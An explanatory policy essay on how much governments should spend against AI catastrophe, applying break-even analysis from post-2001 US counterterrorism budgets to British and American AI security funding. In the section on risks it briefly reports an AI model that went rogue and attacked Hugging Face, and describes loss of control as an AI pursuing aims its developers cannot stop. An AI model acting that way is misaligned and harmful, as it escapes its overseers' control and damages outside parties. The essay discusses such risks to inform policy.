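# How Much to Spend on Defences Against AI Catastrophe: Lessons from Counterterrorism Budgets

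## What a budget for rare disasters has to decide

Governments pay to guard against events that are unlikely in any one year but very damaging when they happen, such as pandemics, dam failures and terrorist attacks. Some have begun to do the same for threats from artificial intelligence. The United States opened an AI safety office in 2023, and in October 2026 Britain announced several hundred million pounds for defences against threats that AI makes worse. The most severe of these threats is an AI catastrophe, an event that AI causes or enables and that kills very large numbers of people or does comparable damage, with human extinction as the extreme case. No such event has happened, and perhaps none will.

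Suppose a finance ministry official has $300 million a year to spend, and one department wants all of it for defences against a single rare disaster. Refusing will look reckless if the disaster comes. If the official agrees and nothing happens, nobody will be able to tell whether the money prevented the disaster or it was never going to happen. The health and transport departments also want the money, and their results show up in the statistics every year.

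### Putting a price on a risk

The usual tool for such choices is cost-benefit analysis, which compares a measure's cost with the money value of the harm analysts expect it to prevent. Suppose a city of one million people faces a 1 percent chance each year of a disaster that would kill 10,000 residents. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the loss, or 100 deaths a year. That is a long-run average, and in almost every year nobody would die.

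To compare deaths with dollars, American agencies use the value of a statistical life (VSL), the amount they assign to preventing one expected death, now about $10 million or more. The figure comes largely from what people accept in exchange for small changes in their own risk, not from pricing a known person's life. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that carries an additional 1-in-10,000 chance of death, then 10,000 such workers collect $10 million between them, and on average one of them dies. At a VSL of $10 million, a 1-in-10,000 cut in risk is therefore worth $1,000 per person.

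Each resident of the imaginary city faces that same risk, since a 1 percent chance of disaster times a 1 percent chance of dying in it is 1 in 10,000. Removing the danger would therefore be worth $1,000 per resident, or $1 billion a year for the city. A defence that halves the danger is worth $500 million a year, so the official should be interested in it at $300 million but not at $700 million.

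Even at $300 million, the disaster defence may be the wrong purchase. If spending the same money on road junctions and ambulances would save 60 people a year, and the defence would save an expected 50, then choosing the defence means ten more expected deaths a year. Economists use the term opportunity cost for what the money would have achieved in its best other use. Departments that defend their spending one programme at a time seldom mention it.

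This calculation is easy only because the example specifies the probability. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000 a year instead of 1 percent, the benefit of the same defence would drop from $500 million to $5 million. For a disaster without precedent, officials have no record to show which probability is closer to the truth. The value of preventing the deaths is uncertain too. VSL estimates come from people's choices about small risks to themselves, and multiplying VSL by 10,000 simultaneous deaths treats one ruined city as no worse than 10,000 unconnected accidents.

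### The precedent of September 2001

The United States faced a decision of this kind after 11 September 2001, when hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people. Congress created the Transportation Security Administration that November and the Department of Homeland Security a year later. By one later tally, the increase in domestic security spending over the following decade came to more than a trillion dollars.

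Four features of that episode carry over to AI. Attacks on that scale were so rare that past deaths gave officials little guidance about future ones. People also dreaded them, and voters who dread something want action on it however unlikely it is. The threat was uncertain because officials did not know how many plotters there were or where they would strike, and plotters could switch to whichever target the government had left undefended. And the demand for money had no natural end, because after the airports there were ports, stadiums and bridges to protect, each vulnerable in some way. The record is unusually useful because economists and engineers later examined what the spending had bought.

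American counterterrorism spending followed an attack, whereas governments are weighing AI spending before any catastrophe. AI budgets could still grow roughly as the homeland security budget did, after a scare. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer for *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* that little may happen until "some scary thing happens, or somebody gets spooked", after which there may be sudden interest in a much bigger American testing office.

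### What could go wrong, and what money can do about it

One route to catastrophe is misuse. Releasing a dangerous pathogen has so far required rare skills, but the British government thinks increasingly capable AI could lower the barriers to doing harm (Cabinet Office, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026). The evidence is more concrete for cyberattacks, a second kind of misuse. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026 was a marked jump in the ability of AI models to carry out large-scale attacks on their own. Weeks after the release, the American agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos.

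The other route is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not set and they cannot readily stop it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a congressman cited the attack the same week as a reason to spend more on testing. The attack fell far short of catastrophe, but it shows that an AI system can escape its developer's control and do damage outside the laboratory, which is the first step in any larger disaster of this kind.

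Public money can reduce the expected loss from a catastrophe by lowering its probability or by limiting the damage. Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend, lowers the probability. So does testing models before release, but only if somebody acts on the results. Disease surveillance, vaccines and repaired software mostly limit the damage. Transformer points out that in the United States, no federal agency or AI company has a legal duty to listen to the government's testers.

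### Budgets at the end of 2026

Britain has the clearest recent package of AI security funding. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) sets out four security programmes, and Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) gives the rest of a package worth around £600 million. The published items add up to £621 million, about two thirds of it for defence.

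| Item | £ million | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 | Detecting biological threats; medical countermeasures |
| AI Security Institute (additional money) | 120 | Testing advanced models; research; technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre | 70 | Finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 | Using AI agents in cyber defence |
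| **Defence** | **415** | |
| Fund for British AI companies | 60 | Investment, including robotics |
| AI research and procurement contracts | 60 | Support for AI development |
| Regional mayors | 30 | Local AI work |
| Research on AI's economic impact | 23 | Jobs and industry |
| Chip design academy | 18 | Training |
| Prize for AI solutions to policy problems | 15 | Healthcare first |
| **Other** | **206** | |

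Only the £120 million for the AI Security Institute pays for studying AI systems. The remaining £295 million of defence money goes on protecting people and networks from what people or systems might do with AI. That split may be sensible. Much of the £295 million would be useful even if AI turned out harmless, since the biosecurity programme will also help against natural outbreaks. Anyone estimating its value should count that benefit, but should not then describe the whole sum as spending on AI safety.

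The biosecurity programme includes a new AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. The government also advertises up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic for the lab, but the Cabinet Office says this support consists of computing and model credits, access to models and technical help. It should be counted separately from the public money, because a credit can cost its supplier less than its face value and can be spent only on what the supplier sells.

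The Institute's new money adds to the £240 million that the government had already allotted it in a 2025 settlement, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Both sums cover more than one year. The best guide to the Institute's annual budget is ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story that puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the Institute's. That implies about $80 million a year for the Institute.

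The American centre began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by November 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, though the White House recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to it as well. Its appropriation has been $10 million for three years running. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, raises the 2026 total to about $15 million. That is a very small fraction of one percent of what the country added to homeland security spending in an average year after 2001.

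In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363, a bill that would write the centre into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to appropriate the money in a separate law each year. The sponsor, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million but withdrew it, conceding that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required".

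Transformer traces the $20 million figure to a procedural rule that stops a bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, and that ceiling was $20 million. Nobody had based the figure on an estimate of the risk.

The Institute for Progress estimated the centre's needs from its workload. It listed the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gives the centre, and costed the staff, computing and contracts for each at about $350,000 a year per technical expert. It put the cost of a limited centre that ran basic tests for biological and cyber risks at $26 million a year, and of one equipped for every task at $84 million. The administration's request for 2027, $27 million, is close to the lower figure. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* starts from catastrophic risks instead, and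 proposes $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set the centre up.

The Institute for Progress calls its $84 million for the centre an exceptional return on investment and compares it with the price of one F-35A fighter. The comparison shows that the country can afford the centre, but showing a return would require an estimate of the harm the centre would prevent. Funding for 2027 is also unsettled. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* includes $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole, and Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* notes that the government is funded by a stopgap law that expires on 11 December 2026.

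Much larger sums are labelled "AI" but have little to do with defence. In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion for the use of AI in scientific research, to be spent on research awards, datasets and facilities (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). That is 500 times the testing centre's annual appropriation, and adding the two together would make the United States look like a heavy spender on AI risk. Britain's figures could be misread in the same way, because the Institute's £240 million was part of a £2 billion plan to spread the use of AI. The AI Biosecurity Lab is a borderline case because it does science with AI, but its purpose is protection, so its money should be counted as defence.

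An official who has stripped the budget down to defence money still has these questions to answer:

1. Is the defence worth buying at all, when nobody can read the probability off a record?
2. How much should the total be? Obernolte's $100 million a year is thousands of times smaller than the sums the economist Charles Jones has estimated, which run to a percent or more of national income.
3. Which measures should get the money? A pound for vaccines is a pound less for testing models.
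4. Where should it go, when every region can name something worth protecting and the next target is unknown?
5. How will anyone know whether it worked, given that a year without a catastrophe is what both a good defence and a needless one would produce?

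## The break-even test applied to counterterrorism

John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, and Mark Stewart, a civil engineer at the University of Newcastle in Australia, produced the trillion-dollar tally of American homeland security spending. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) asked whether the extra safety from this spending was worth the cost, and they found no sign that the Department of Homeland Security had worked this out. Officials had spent ten years asking whether the country was safer, which Mueller and Stewart called the wrong question because even one guard at one door makes a country safer.

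| Added cost since 2001 (billions of 2010 dollars) | 2009 alone | 2001–11 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal homeland security | 50 | 360 |
| Federal intelligence | 15 | 110 |
| State and local government | 10 | 110 |
| Private firms | 10 | 110 |
| Airport screening delays | 10 | 100 |
| Terrorism insurance premiums | 4 | 40 |
| Road deaths among people avoiding airport delays | 3 | 32 |
| Lost output and consumer welfare | 30 | 245 |
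| **Total** | **132** | **1,107** |

The tally leaves out the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. It includes road deaths because security queues lead some travellers to drive short distances, which is far more dangerous than flying. One study estimated 500 or more extra deaths a year. For their test, Mueller and Stewart counted only the first three rows for 2009, which add up to $75 billion. Leaving out the other rows makes the spending easier to justify.

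### The equation

The yearly benefit of a defence is the product of three numbers:

> benefit = probability of a successful attack × losses from the attack × risk reduction

Risk reduction is the fraction of the expected loss that the defence removes, by stopping attacks or limiting the damage. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy*, explain the equation with a dangerous bend in a road. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the bend causes one crash every ten years, each crash costs $5 million, and a barrier would halve the damage. The barrier is worth 0.1 × $5 million × 0.5, or $250,000 a year.

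A highway engineer can look up how often cars crash at the bend. Nobody can do that for large terrorist attacks, so Mueller and Stewart set the benefit equal to the cost and solve for the probability:

> break-even probability = cost ÷ (losses × risk reduction)

If the barrier costs $100,000 a year, it pays for itself when crashes happen at least once every 25 years. The reader then only has to judge whether the real danger is above or below this threshold, which is often easier than estimating the danger itself. When the threshold is above one, it is a number of attacks per year rather than a probability.

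Mueller and Stewart measure risk reduction against the risk that a country with no defences would face. They assume that the security measures of 2001, together with a more alert public, removed 50 percent of that risk, and that the new spending removed a further 45 percent, leaving 5 percent.

Neither percentage is a measurement, but Mueller and Stewart give reasons to think that they overstate the benefit of the new spending. Governments usually buy the cheap and effective measures first, as a highway department puts up a warning sign before it rebuilds the road. *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (2014) cites a study of shopping centres in which reporting suspicious packages cut the risk by 60 percent, while searching bags at the entrances, which is expensive and inconvenient, cut it by 15 percent. Michael Sheehan, a former head of counterterrorism for the New York police, wrote that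 the big successes after 2001 had little to do with the new programmes. At no cost to the taxpayer, passengers and crew overpowered the men who tried to blow up airliners with a shoe bomb in 2001 and an underwear bomb in 2009, and a street vendor reported the car bomb in Times Square in 2010.

### The results

A small but successful attack might do $100 million of damage, which Mueller and Stewart consider a high figure. The break-even rate is then $75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45), or 1,667 attacks a year, which is more than four a day. The table below repeats the calculation for larger losses. Its last three columns give the benefit minus the cost, in billions of dollars a year, if the yearly chance of such an attack is 1, 5 or 10 percent.

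| Loss per attack | Comparable event | Break-even frequency | Net benefit at 1% | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Times Square bomb, had it worked | 1,667 a year | −75 | −75 | −75 |
| $1 billion | Times Square bomb, on a much higher estimate | 167 a year | −75 | −75 | −75 |
| $5 billion | London bombings, 2005 | 33 a year | −75 | −75 | −75 |
| $200 billion | 11 September 2001 | about 1 a year | −74 | −71 | −66 |
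| $1 trillion | Nuclear bomb in a port | 1 in 6 years | −71 | −53 | −30 |
| $5 trillion | Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Terminal | 1 in 30 years | −53 | +38 | +150 |

If the country faced one London-size attack every year, each dollar of the new spending would buy three cents of benefit. For the spending to break even, the country would have to face an attack on the scale of September 2001 almost every year, and only one has ever happened.

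The figure of 1,667 is the number of attacks a year that would succeed in a country with no defences. The 2011 article wrongly describes all of them as attacks that the new spending must stop. The older measures would stop 833 and 83 would get through, so the new spending has to stop 750, or about two a day, which is how Mueller and Stewart put it in their 2014 policy paper. The correction matters more for the nuclear attack at the bottom of the table. An official in 2001 already had the older defences, which on these assumptions had halved the nuclear danger, so the threshold for that official was one attack in 60 years instead of one in 30.

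The percentages for risk reduction are invented, but Mueller and Stewart reran the test with values from 10 to 100 percent. Even if the spending eliminated the risk entirely, it would break even only if there would otherwise be 750 attacks a year, each causing $100 million in losses. For attacks on the scale of 2001, the threshold falls from four a year to one every two or three years as the risk reduction rises from 10 to 100 percent. Varying the risk reduction therefore changes the threshold about tenfold, whereas varying the size of the loss changes it by a factor of 50,000 from the top of the table to the bottom.

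The break-even attack rate is also proportional to cost. The FBI spends about $3 billion a year on counterterrorism, one twenty-fifth of the $75 billion. If this spending removes 90 percent of the risk, it pays for itself by preventing one attack like the one in 2001 every 60 years. The authors accept that some readers will find this plausible enough to justify the FBI's budget.

### The nuclear exception

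In the last row, the verdict reverses at quite modest probabilities. If a nuclear attack on Manhattan has a 5 percent chance each year, the $75 billion is worth spending, and at 10 percent it returns three times its cost. Respected people have given higher figures, such as the physicist Richard Garwin, who in 2007 put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20 percent a year. If the chance were that high for New York alone, the protection would be worth $450 billion a year.

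Mueller and Stewart reply that people who fear a nuclear attack should spend money on preventing one. Governments could keep better track of nuclear material, for instance, and run sting operations against those who try to sell it. That fear does not justify spending on guards, scanners and concrete barriers, which could do little against an atomic bomb.

The reply is sound. The table uses a 45 percent reduction from the new money for every kind of risk, including nuclear risk. Yet Stewart and Mueller had called protecting the population against a nuclear attack "a rather hopeless enterprise" in an earlier report, *Assessing the Costs and Benefits of United States Homeland Security Spending*. If the $75 billion removed only 5 percent of the nuclear risk, the break-even probability would rise from 3.3 percent a year to 30 percent. A programme aimed at nuclear smuggling that cost $1 billion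 a year and removed 10 percent of the risk would break even at a probability of only 0.2 percent a year.

This answer also limits what the headline result can prove. A large general budget fails the break-even test, but a small programme aimed at the worst outcome could pass it at a probability that few people could confidently rule out.

### Cost per life saved

In that earlier report, Stewart and Mueller excluded nuclear attacks and calculated the cost per life saved. They counted only the increase in federal spending, which by 2007 had reached $32.1 billion a year after inflation, and divided it by three estimates of the lives it saved.

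- Terrorists killed 3,338 people in the United States from 1970 to 2001, or 104 a year. If the new spending halved that toll, it saved 52 lives a year, at $617 million each. This was the authors' best estimate.
- If it ended terrorism in the country altogether, it saved 104 lives a year, at $309 million each.
- If it prevented a second attack like that of September 2001 in the six years that followed, it saved 500 lives a year, at $64 million each.

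American agencies were generally unwilling to pay more than $1 million to $10 million to save a life. By some estimates, putting a working smoke alarm in every home would have saved 890 lives a year at about $200,000 each.

These figures depend heavily on the attacks of September 2001. Those attacks and the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 account for 3,194 of the 3,338 deaths, and without them the average falls from 104 a year to between four and five. Anyone who regards 2001 as a freak event should therefore put the cost per life much higher. The calculation also leaves out damage to property and the economy, on the grounds that counting it would roughly double the benefit, but counting the economic drag of the taxes that fund the spending would roughly double the cost.

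In 2014 Mueller and Stewart made a similar calculation for all domestic counterterrorism, which they estimated cost $100 billion a year. Even at $14 million per life, twice the usual value, the spending would have to prevent about 7,000 deaths a year to break even. They contrast this with the Los Angeles police, who cost $1.3 billion a year and would break even by saving 185 lives a year at the usual value. The city has about 300 homicides and as many road deaths each year, so it is easy to believe that its police save 185 lives.

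### Did the spending cause the quiet?

Many people have argued that attacks were rare because the spending prevented them. Former vice president Dick Cheney said in 2009 that the measures taken after 2001 had saved perhaps hundreds of thousands of lives. The journalist Peter Bergen made the more modest claim that defences were working.

Mueller and Stewart respond in *Terrorism and Bathtubs* (2018) by examining 124 plots by Islamist extremists against targets in the United States from September 2001 to the end of 2017. The plotters carried out 27 in some form and killed people in ten, for an average of six deaths a year. The authorities broke up the other 97 plots. Most of the people behind these were so inept that Mueller and Stewart think leaving them alone might have raised the toll to only 12 or 18 deaths a year.

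Officials often told the Washington Post reporter Dana Priest that the government had kept many more plots secret, but when she asked for examples, even in the most general terms, they gave her none. Marc Sageman, a terrorism specialist with access to the intelligence, told Mueller that he had seen no significant disrupted plot that the government had not disclosed.

The authors also doubt that security measures deterred many attackers. They accept that guards and fences steer plotters away from military bases and airports, but a determined plotter could choose a shopping centre or a train instead. There were also few plots in the months after September 2001, before most of the new measures were in place.

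Their comparison with Britain is weaker. They note that Britain spends about half as much as the United States in proportion to its size and, like the United States, has lost about six people a year to terrorism since 2001. But Britain has about a fifth of the American population, so its death rate is about five times as high. That could mean that the extra American money helped or, as they believe, that Britain faces a greater threat.

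A better way to test the objection is to use the break-even test's own assumptions, under which 5 percent of attacks get past all the defences. If the spending paid for itself by stopping Times Square-size bombs, 83 such bombs would still go off every year. If it did so by stopping London-size attacks, the United States would still suffer one or two a year. Nothing close to either has happened. To maintain that the spending pays for itself, a defender would have to say that the defences stop well over 99 percent of attacks and that hundreds of plotters a year are trying.

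The test is much weaker for the largest attacks. If the spending only just paid for itself against attacks like the one in 2001, one would get through about every 24 years, and most decades would pass without any. For a nuclear attack, the gap would be 600 years. So a quiet decade is good evidence that the money did not prevent hundreds of bombings, but almost no evidence about whether it prevented one enormous attack.

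Judging the threat by the plotters whom the police caught may also understate it, because the no-fly list and stricter borders may have kept more capable terrorists out, leaving only local amateurs to count. Mueller and Stewart concede that such measures have "doubtless been helpful", but they point out that foreign groups apparently got virtually nobody into the country among some two billion legal entries. They conclude that the groups were either incompetent or hardly trying.

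### Enemies who learn

A related criticism is that past attacks are a poor guide to what opponents will do if they want to do worse. The journalist Jeffrey Goldberg pointed out that bathtubs are not conspiring with other bathtubs to kill more people. *The Bathtub Fallacy and Risks of Terrorism* (Anderson, 2017) discusses a statistical version of this criticism by the columnist Justin Fox. A few huge attacks account for much of the harm from terrorism, so even 50 years of data may not show how much harm to expect next year. Similarly, American house prices fell nationally after 2006, following more than 50 years without a national decline.

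Mueller and Stewart respond by citing alarming forecasts that proved wrong. In 2004 the Harvard scholar Graham Allison judged a nuclear terrorist attack on America within ten years more likely than not, and Garwin's estimate of 20 percent a year implied a 91 percent chance of an explosion by 2018. Neither forecast came true. Apart from driving vehicles into crowds, terrorists have changed their methods little, and almost no other attack has done even a tenth as much damage as those of 2001. Mueller and Stewart add that deaths from tornadoes can vary twentyfold from one year to the next, yet analysts can still study the risk.

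The failed forecasts are evidence against yearly probabilities as high as 20 percent. They are only weak evidence against 3.3 percent, the break-even figure for the nuclear attack, because at that probability 11 years would pass without an attack more than two times in three. The tornado comparison misses the critics' point that terrorists, unlike tornadoes, can acquire new weapons. The part of the argument that still holds is the demand that critics explain why terrorists would suddenly become so much more capable. For terrorism in 2018 that was a reasonable demand, because the available weapons had barely changed.

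### Bathtubs, fear and the duty of the state

Goldberg's bathtub comparison is one that Mueller and Stewart helped to popularize. In 2011, 431 Americans drowned in bathtubs, a risk of about 1 in 725,000. From 2002 to 2016, terrorists of all kinds killed 117 people in the United States, a yearly risk of about 1 in 39 million.

Critics began calling this the bathtub fallacy, a phrase from the Financial Times columnist Janan Ganesh that Bloomberg View's *Stop Telling Me How Dangerous My Bathtub Is* repeated in 2017. Ganesh argued that a fiftyfold rise in bathroom deaths would not threaten civil order, but the same rise in terrorism deaths would. Jennie Easterly and Joshua Geltzer, who worked on counterterrorism in the Obama administration, argued in an article reprinted by GantNews that terrorism scares people in a way other violence does not, and that this justifies spending more to counter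 it. The risk analyst Baruch Fischhoff told Fox that people accept risks from things that benefit them, such as bathtubs.

Mueller and Stewart agree that counting deaths is only a first step, and they include the cost of fear in the losses. For the London bombings, they estimate losses of $400 million for the 52 lives, $100 million for property and $4.5 billion for lost tourism, trade and other indirect harm. The total is nearly $100 million per death. A study for the Department of Homeland Security had suggested doubling the value of a life for terrorism deaths, which gives a far lower figure.

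By then the United States was spending about $115 billion a year on domestic counterterrorism, including both the older defences and those added after 2001. To justify that spending, these defences would have to avert 23 London-size attacks a year. If they averted only one a year, fear and lost trust would have to raise its true cost from $5 billion to $115 billion.

People's behaviour after attacks suggests that the true cost was far lower. Air travel took more than three years to recover after September 2001, but hotel occupancy in Orlando was slightly higher in early 2017 than a year earlier, before a gunman killed 49 people there. The damage may be greater elsewhere. Studies in Europe found that terrorism lowered people's satisfaction with their lives, which the authors attribute to places such as Northern Ireland, where the violence went on for years. They also point out that the spending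 did little to reduce fear. After more than a trillion dollars, many Americans still told pollsters that they felt no safer from terrorism than before 2001.

Eran Fish's peer-reviewed paper *Why It Is Not Unreasonable to Fear Terrorism* (2023) criticises the bathtub comparison and names Mueller and Stewart. Fish imagines a gunman about to fire one bullet into a crowd of 1,000. If 9,000 more people join the crowd, each person's risk falls to a tenth of what it was, but the gunman is just as dangerous and one person will still be shot. So in a large country, a threat can be serious even when the risk to each person is tiny.

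This is a fair objection to the bathtub comparison, but it does not affect the break-even test, because the equation uses the total loss from an attack regardless of population size.

Fish also argues that the state has a special duty to protect people from deliberate violence, and this argument does bear on the break-even test. Fish traces the duty to Thomas Hobbes and finds it in human rights law and in South Africa's constitution. Preventing a bathtub drowning, by contrast, is partly the bather's responsibility. On this view, a government may be right to spend more to prevent a murder than an accident.

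The duty Fish describes could justify spending more per life saved, but Fish does not say how much more. Even on the estimate most favourable to the spending, each life saved cost more than six times the $10 million that agencies were reluctant to exceed, and on the best estimate it cost about 60 times the $10 million. Someone would still have to justify a premium that large. Fish also stresses that a real threat does not make every measure against it legitimate.

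### When an attack leads to a war

The last objection is about how governments respond to an attack. The attacks of 2001 helped lead the United States into wars in Afghanistan and Iraq that cost far more than the $200 billion in the table. Mueller and Stewart accept that if another attack would set off a war as expensive as the one in Iraq, the $75 billion could pay for itself by preventing roughly one such attack every thirty years.

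Mueller and Stewart reply that an attack does not force a government into war. Ronald Reagan withdrew American troops from Lebanon after a bombing killed 241 of them, mostly marines, in 1983, and won re-election the next year. After the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie in 1988, the American government relied on patient police work, and the public accepted it. Support for invading Iraq rose after September 2001 but had fallen back to its earlier level before the Bush administration began its campaign for war. They consider refusing to overreact by far the cheapest counterterrorism measure. They add that security spending did not replace war after 2001, because the United States paid for both.

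This is good advice for a president, but an official drawing up a security budget cannot choose how the next president will respond. The official has to count the reaction that seems likely, even if it would be unwise.

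## The same test applied to defences against AI

An official weighing AI defences can use the same equation that Mueller and Stewart applied to homeland security. As an invented example, suppose a department proposes a programme that would cost $1 billion a year, about a hundred times the American testing centre's appropriation, and remove 1 percent of the risk of an AI disaster.

The break-even rate depends heavily on which disaster the official has in mind. For a cyberattack that does $100 billion of damage, half the loss from the September 2001 attacks, it is $1 billion ÷ ($100 billion × 0.01), or one such attack every year. An engineered pandemic that kills one million Americans, slightly fewer than died of COVID-19, is a loss of $10 trillion at a VSL of $10 million, so the programme breaks even if such a pandemic would otherwise happen once in 100 years. If the disaster kills all 340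 million Americans, the loss is $3.4 quadrillion, and the programme breaks even if the disaster would otherwise happen once in about 34,000 years.

The table adds a programme ten times as effective and another a hundred times less effective, at the same price.

| Disaster | Loss | Break-even if the programme removes 10% of the risk | 1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | $100 billion | once in 10 years | once a year | 100 a year |
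| One million American deaths | $10 trillion | once in 1,000 years | once in 100 years | once a year |
| Death of all Americans | $3.4 quadrillion | once in 340,000 years | once in 34,000 years | once in 340 years |

In the counterterrorism test, the risk reduction mattered less than the size of the loss, because guards and police work plainly stop some plots, which sets a minimum for the reduction. Nobody can set a similar minimum for defences against AI. Finding a dangerous ability in a model, for example, removes no risk if the developer releases the model anyway. So the official must estimate both the risk reduction and the size of the loss, which are very uncertain, and either can change whether the spending is justified.

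The official also has to put each programme in the right row. Britain's new money for finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure may well make a $100 billion cyberattack less likely, but it would do little about an AI system its developers had lost control of. Crediting the money with removing 1 percent of the extinction risk would repeat the mistake made with the atomic bomb in the counterterrorism table.

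Dividing a programme's yearly cost by the VSL gives the number of expected lives it has to save each year to pass the same test. A programme that costs $1 billion a year has to save 100. If the disaster would kill everyone in the country, that means cutting its yearly probability by one in 3.4 million. The testing centre that the Institute for Progress costed at $84 million a year would have to save between eight and nine expected lives a year.

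### A calculation with real programmes

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2025) applies cost-benefit analysis to a list of actual proposals. The chapter appeared in *Essays on Longtermism*, a book about the view that improving the long-term future should be a priority, but Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave future generations out of the calculation. They count only American lives, and they define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, through nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or AI.

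The package would run for ten years.

| Part of the package | Cost over ten years ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Federal biodefence plan (vaccines, protective equipment and other measures) | 176.4 |
| Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would monitor water for new pathogens | 122.4 |
| Staff and budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | 0.8 |
| Measures against nuclear war | up to 10 |
| AI safety research and governance | up to 10 |
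| **Total** | **319.6** |

Shulman and Thornley round the total up and use $400 billion. They then work out the benefit in five steps:

1. The package cuts the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points. They put that chance at about 1.85 percent, so the package removes about a twentieth of it.
2. A catastrophe that kills 5 billion of the world's fewer than 9 billion people gives each American at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying. The package therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
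3. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 expected lives.
4. At $7 million per life, the lowest VSL in the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. The benefit arrives later than the cost, so they discount it, which means shrinking a future sum to what it is worth today. At 7 percent a year for ten years, $1.27 trillion becomes $646 billion.

The package returns about $1.60 in benefits for each dollar spent. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive in 2025, so the benefit to them alone is worth $517 billion, which is more than the package costs.

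Most of these choices lower the package's estimated return. Shulman and Thornley count the whole cost at the start and the whole benefit at the end, and their 7 percent discount rate is the higher of the two in the older federal guidance for cost-benefit analysis. The Biden administration revised that guidance, but the revision lasted little more than two months before the Trump administration revoked it, according to the economist Viscusi. The package returns more than $20 for each dollar with a 3 percent rate, the department's main VSL of $11.8 million and a 0.5-point cut in risk, which Shulman and Thornley consider a better estimate than 0.1.

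### The AI share on its own

AI work accounts for only 3 percent of the package, and biological defences for 94 percent. The calculation is therefore mostly about pandemics and does not prove that AI spending is worthwhile.

Spending on AI defences can still be tested separately. If cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, then spending $10 billion is justified if it cuts the risk by at least 0.1 × 10 ÷ 646, or about 0.0015 percentage points (one chance in 65,000), over the decade.

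This $10 billion over ten years is the same total cost as the invented $1 billion-a-year programme. On the bottom row of the first table, that programme would break even if it cut the risk by 0.0003 points over a decade. Shulman and Thornley's threshold is about five times higher because they use a lower VSL, assume that just over half of Americans die, and discount the benefit.

Whether spending could plausibly cut the risk by 0.0015 percentage points depends on how large the risk is. For AI, Shulman and Thornley start from the philosopher Toby Ord's judgement that the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, is 10 percent over a century. That is roughly 1 percent a decade, so the spending would have to remove only about 0.15 percent of the risk. If the true risk is a hundred times smaller, the spending would have to remove about 15 percent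 of it. If the risk is below one in 65,000 a decade, no programme at this price can pass the test, because even removing all the risk would not be enough. Ord's figure may include futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. A calculation that counts only deaths should leave those out, which makes the threshold somewhat harder to meet.

A programme that removes 0.01 percent of the risk would fail the test even on Ord's figure. So a sceptic can accept that AI may be dangerous and still reject the spending, on the grounds that it would do almost nothing to reduce the risk.

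### Strong and weak parts of a package

The 1.6-to-1 return is an average over the whole package, so some parts may be worth less than they cost. Suppose the AI and nuclear work, which cost $20 billion together, supplied 0.06 of the 0.1 points. The biological defences would supply the other 0.04, worth $258 billion, at a cost of $300 billion. The package would pass the test even though 94 percent of the money went to biological defences that failed it. It could also pass if the AI work contributed nothing and the vaccines provided enough benefit to make up for it.

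The benefits of these measures also overlap, so adding up separate estimates for each would overstate what they achieve together. Shulman and Thornley give an invented example in which an engineered pathogen has a 10 percent chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10 percent chance of destroying civilisation. The combined risk is 1 percent. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance and the observatory would halve the second, so either measure alone would cut the risk by half a percentage point. Once one is in place, adding the other would cut it by only a quarter of a point.

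The authors reply that they chose cautious inputs, and they think it plausible that each measure would pass on more reasonable ones. They also argue that the pandemic measures would pay for themselves by preventing outbreaks as bad as COVID-19, even without counting the benefit of preventing rarer disasters. That argument supports the vaccines and the observatory but not alignment research, which has no comparable everyday benefit in their calculation. The AI share of the spending has to pass on its effect on catastrophe alone, but its threshold is so much lower that it may be the easiest part to defend.

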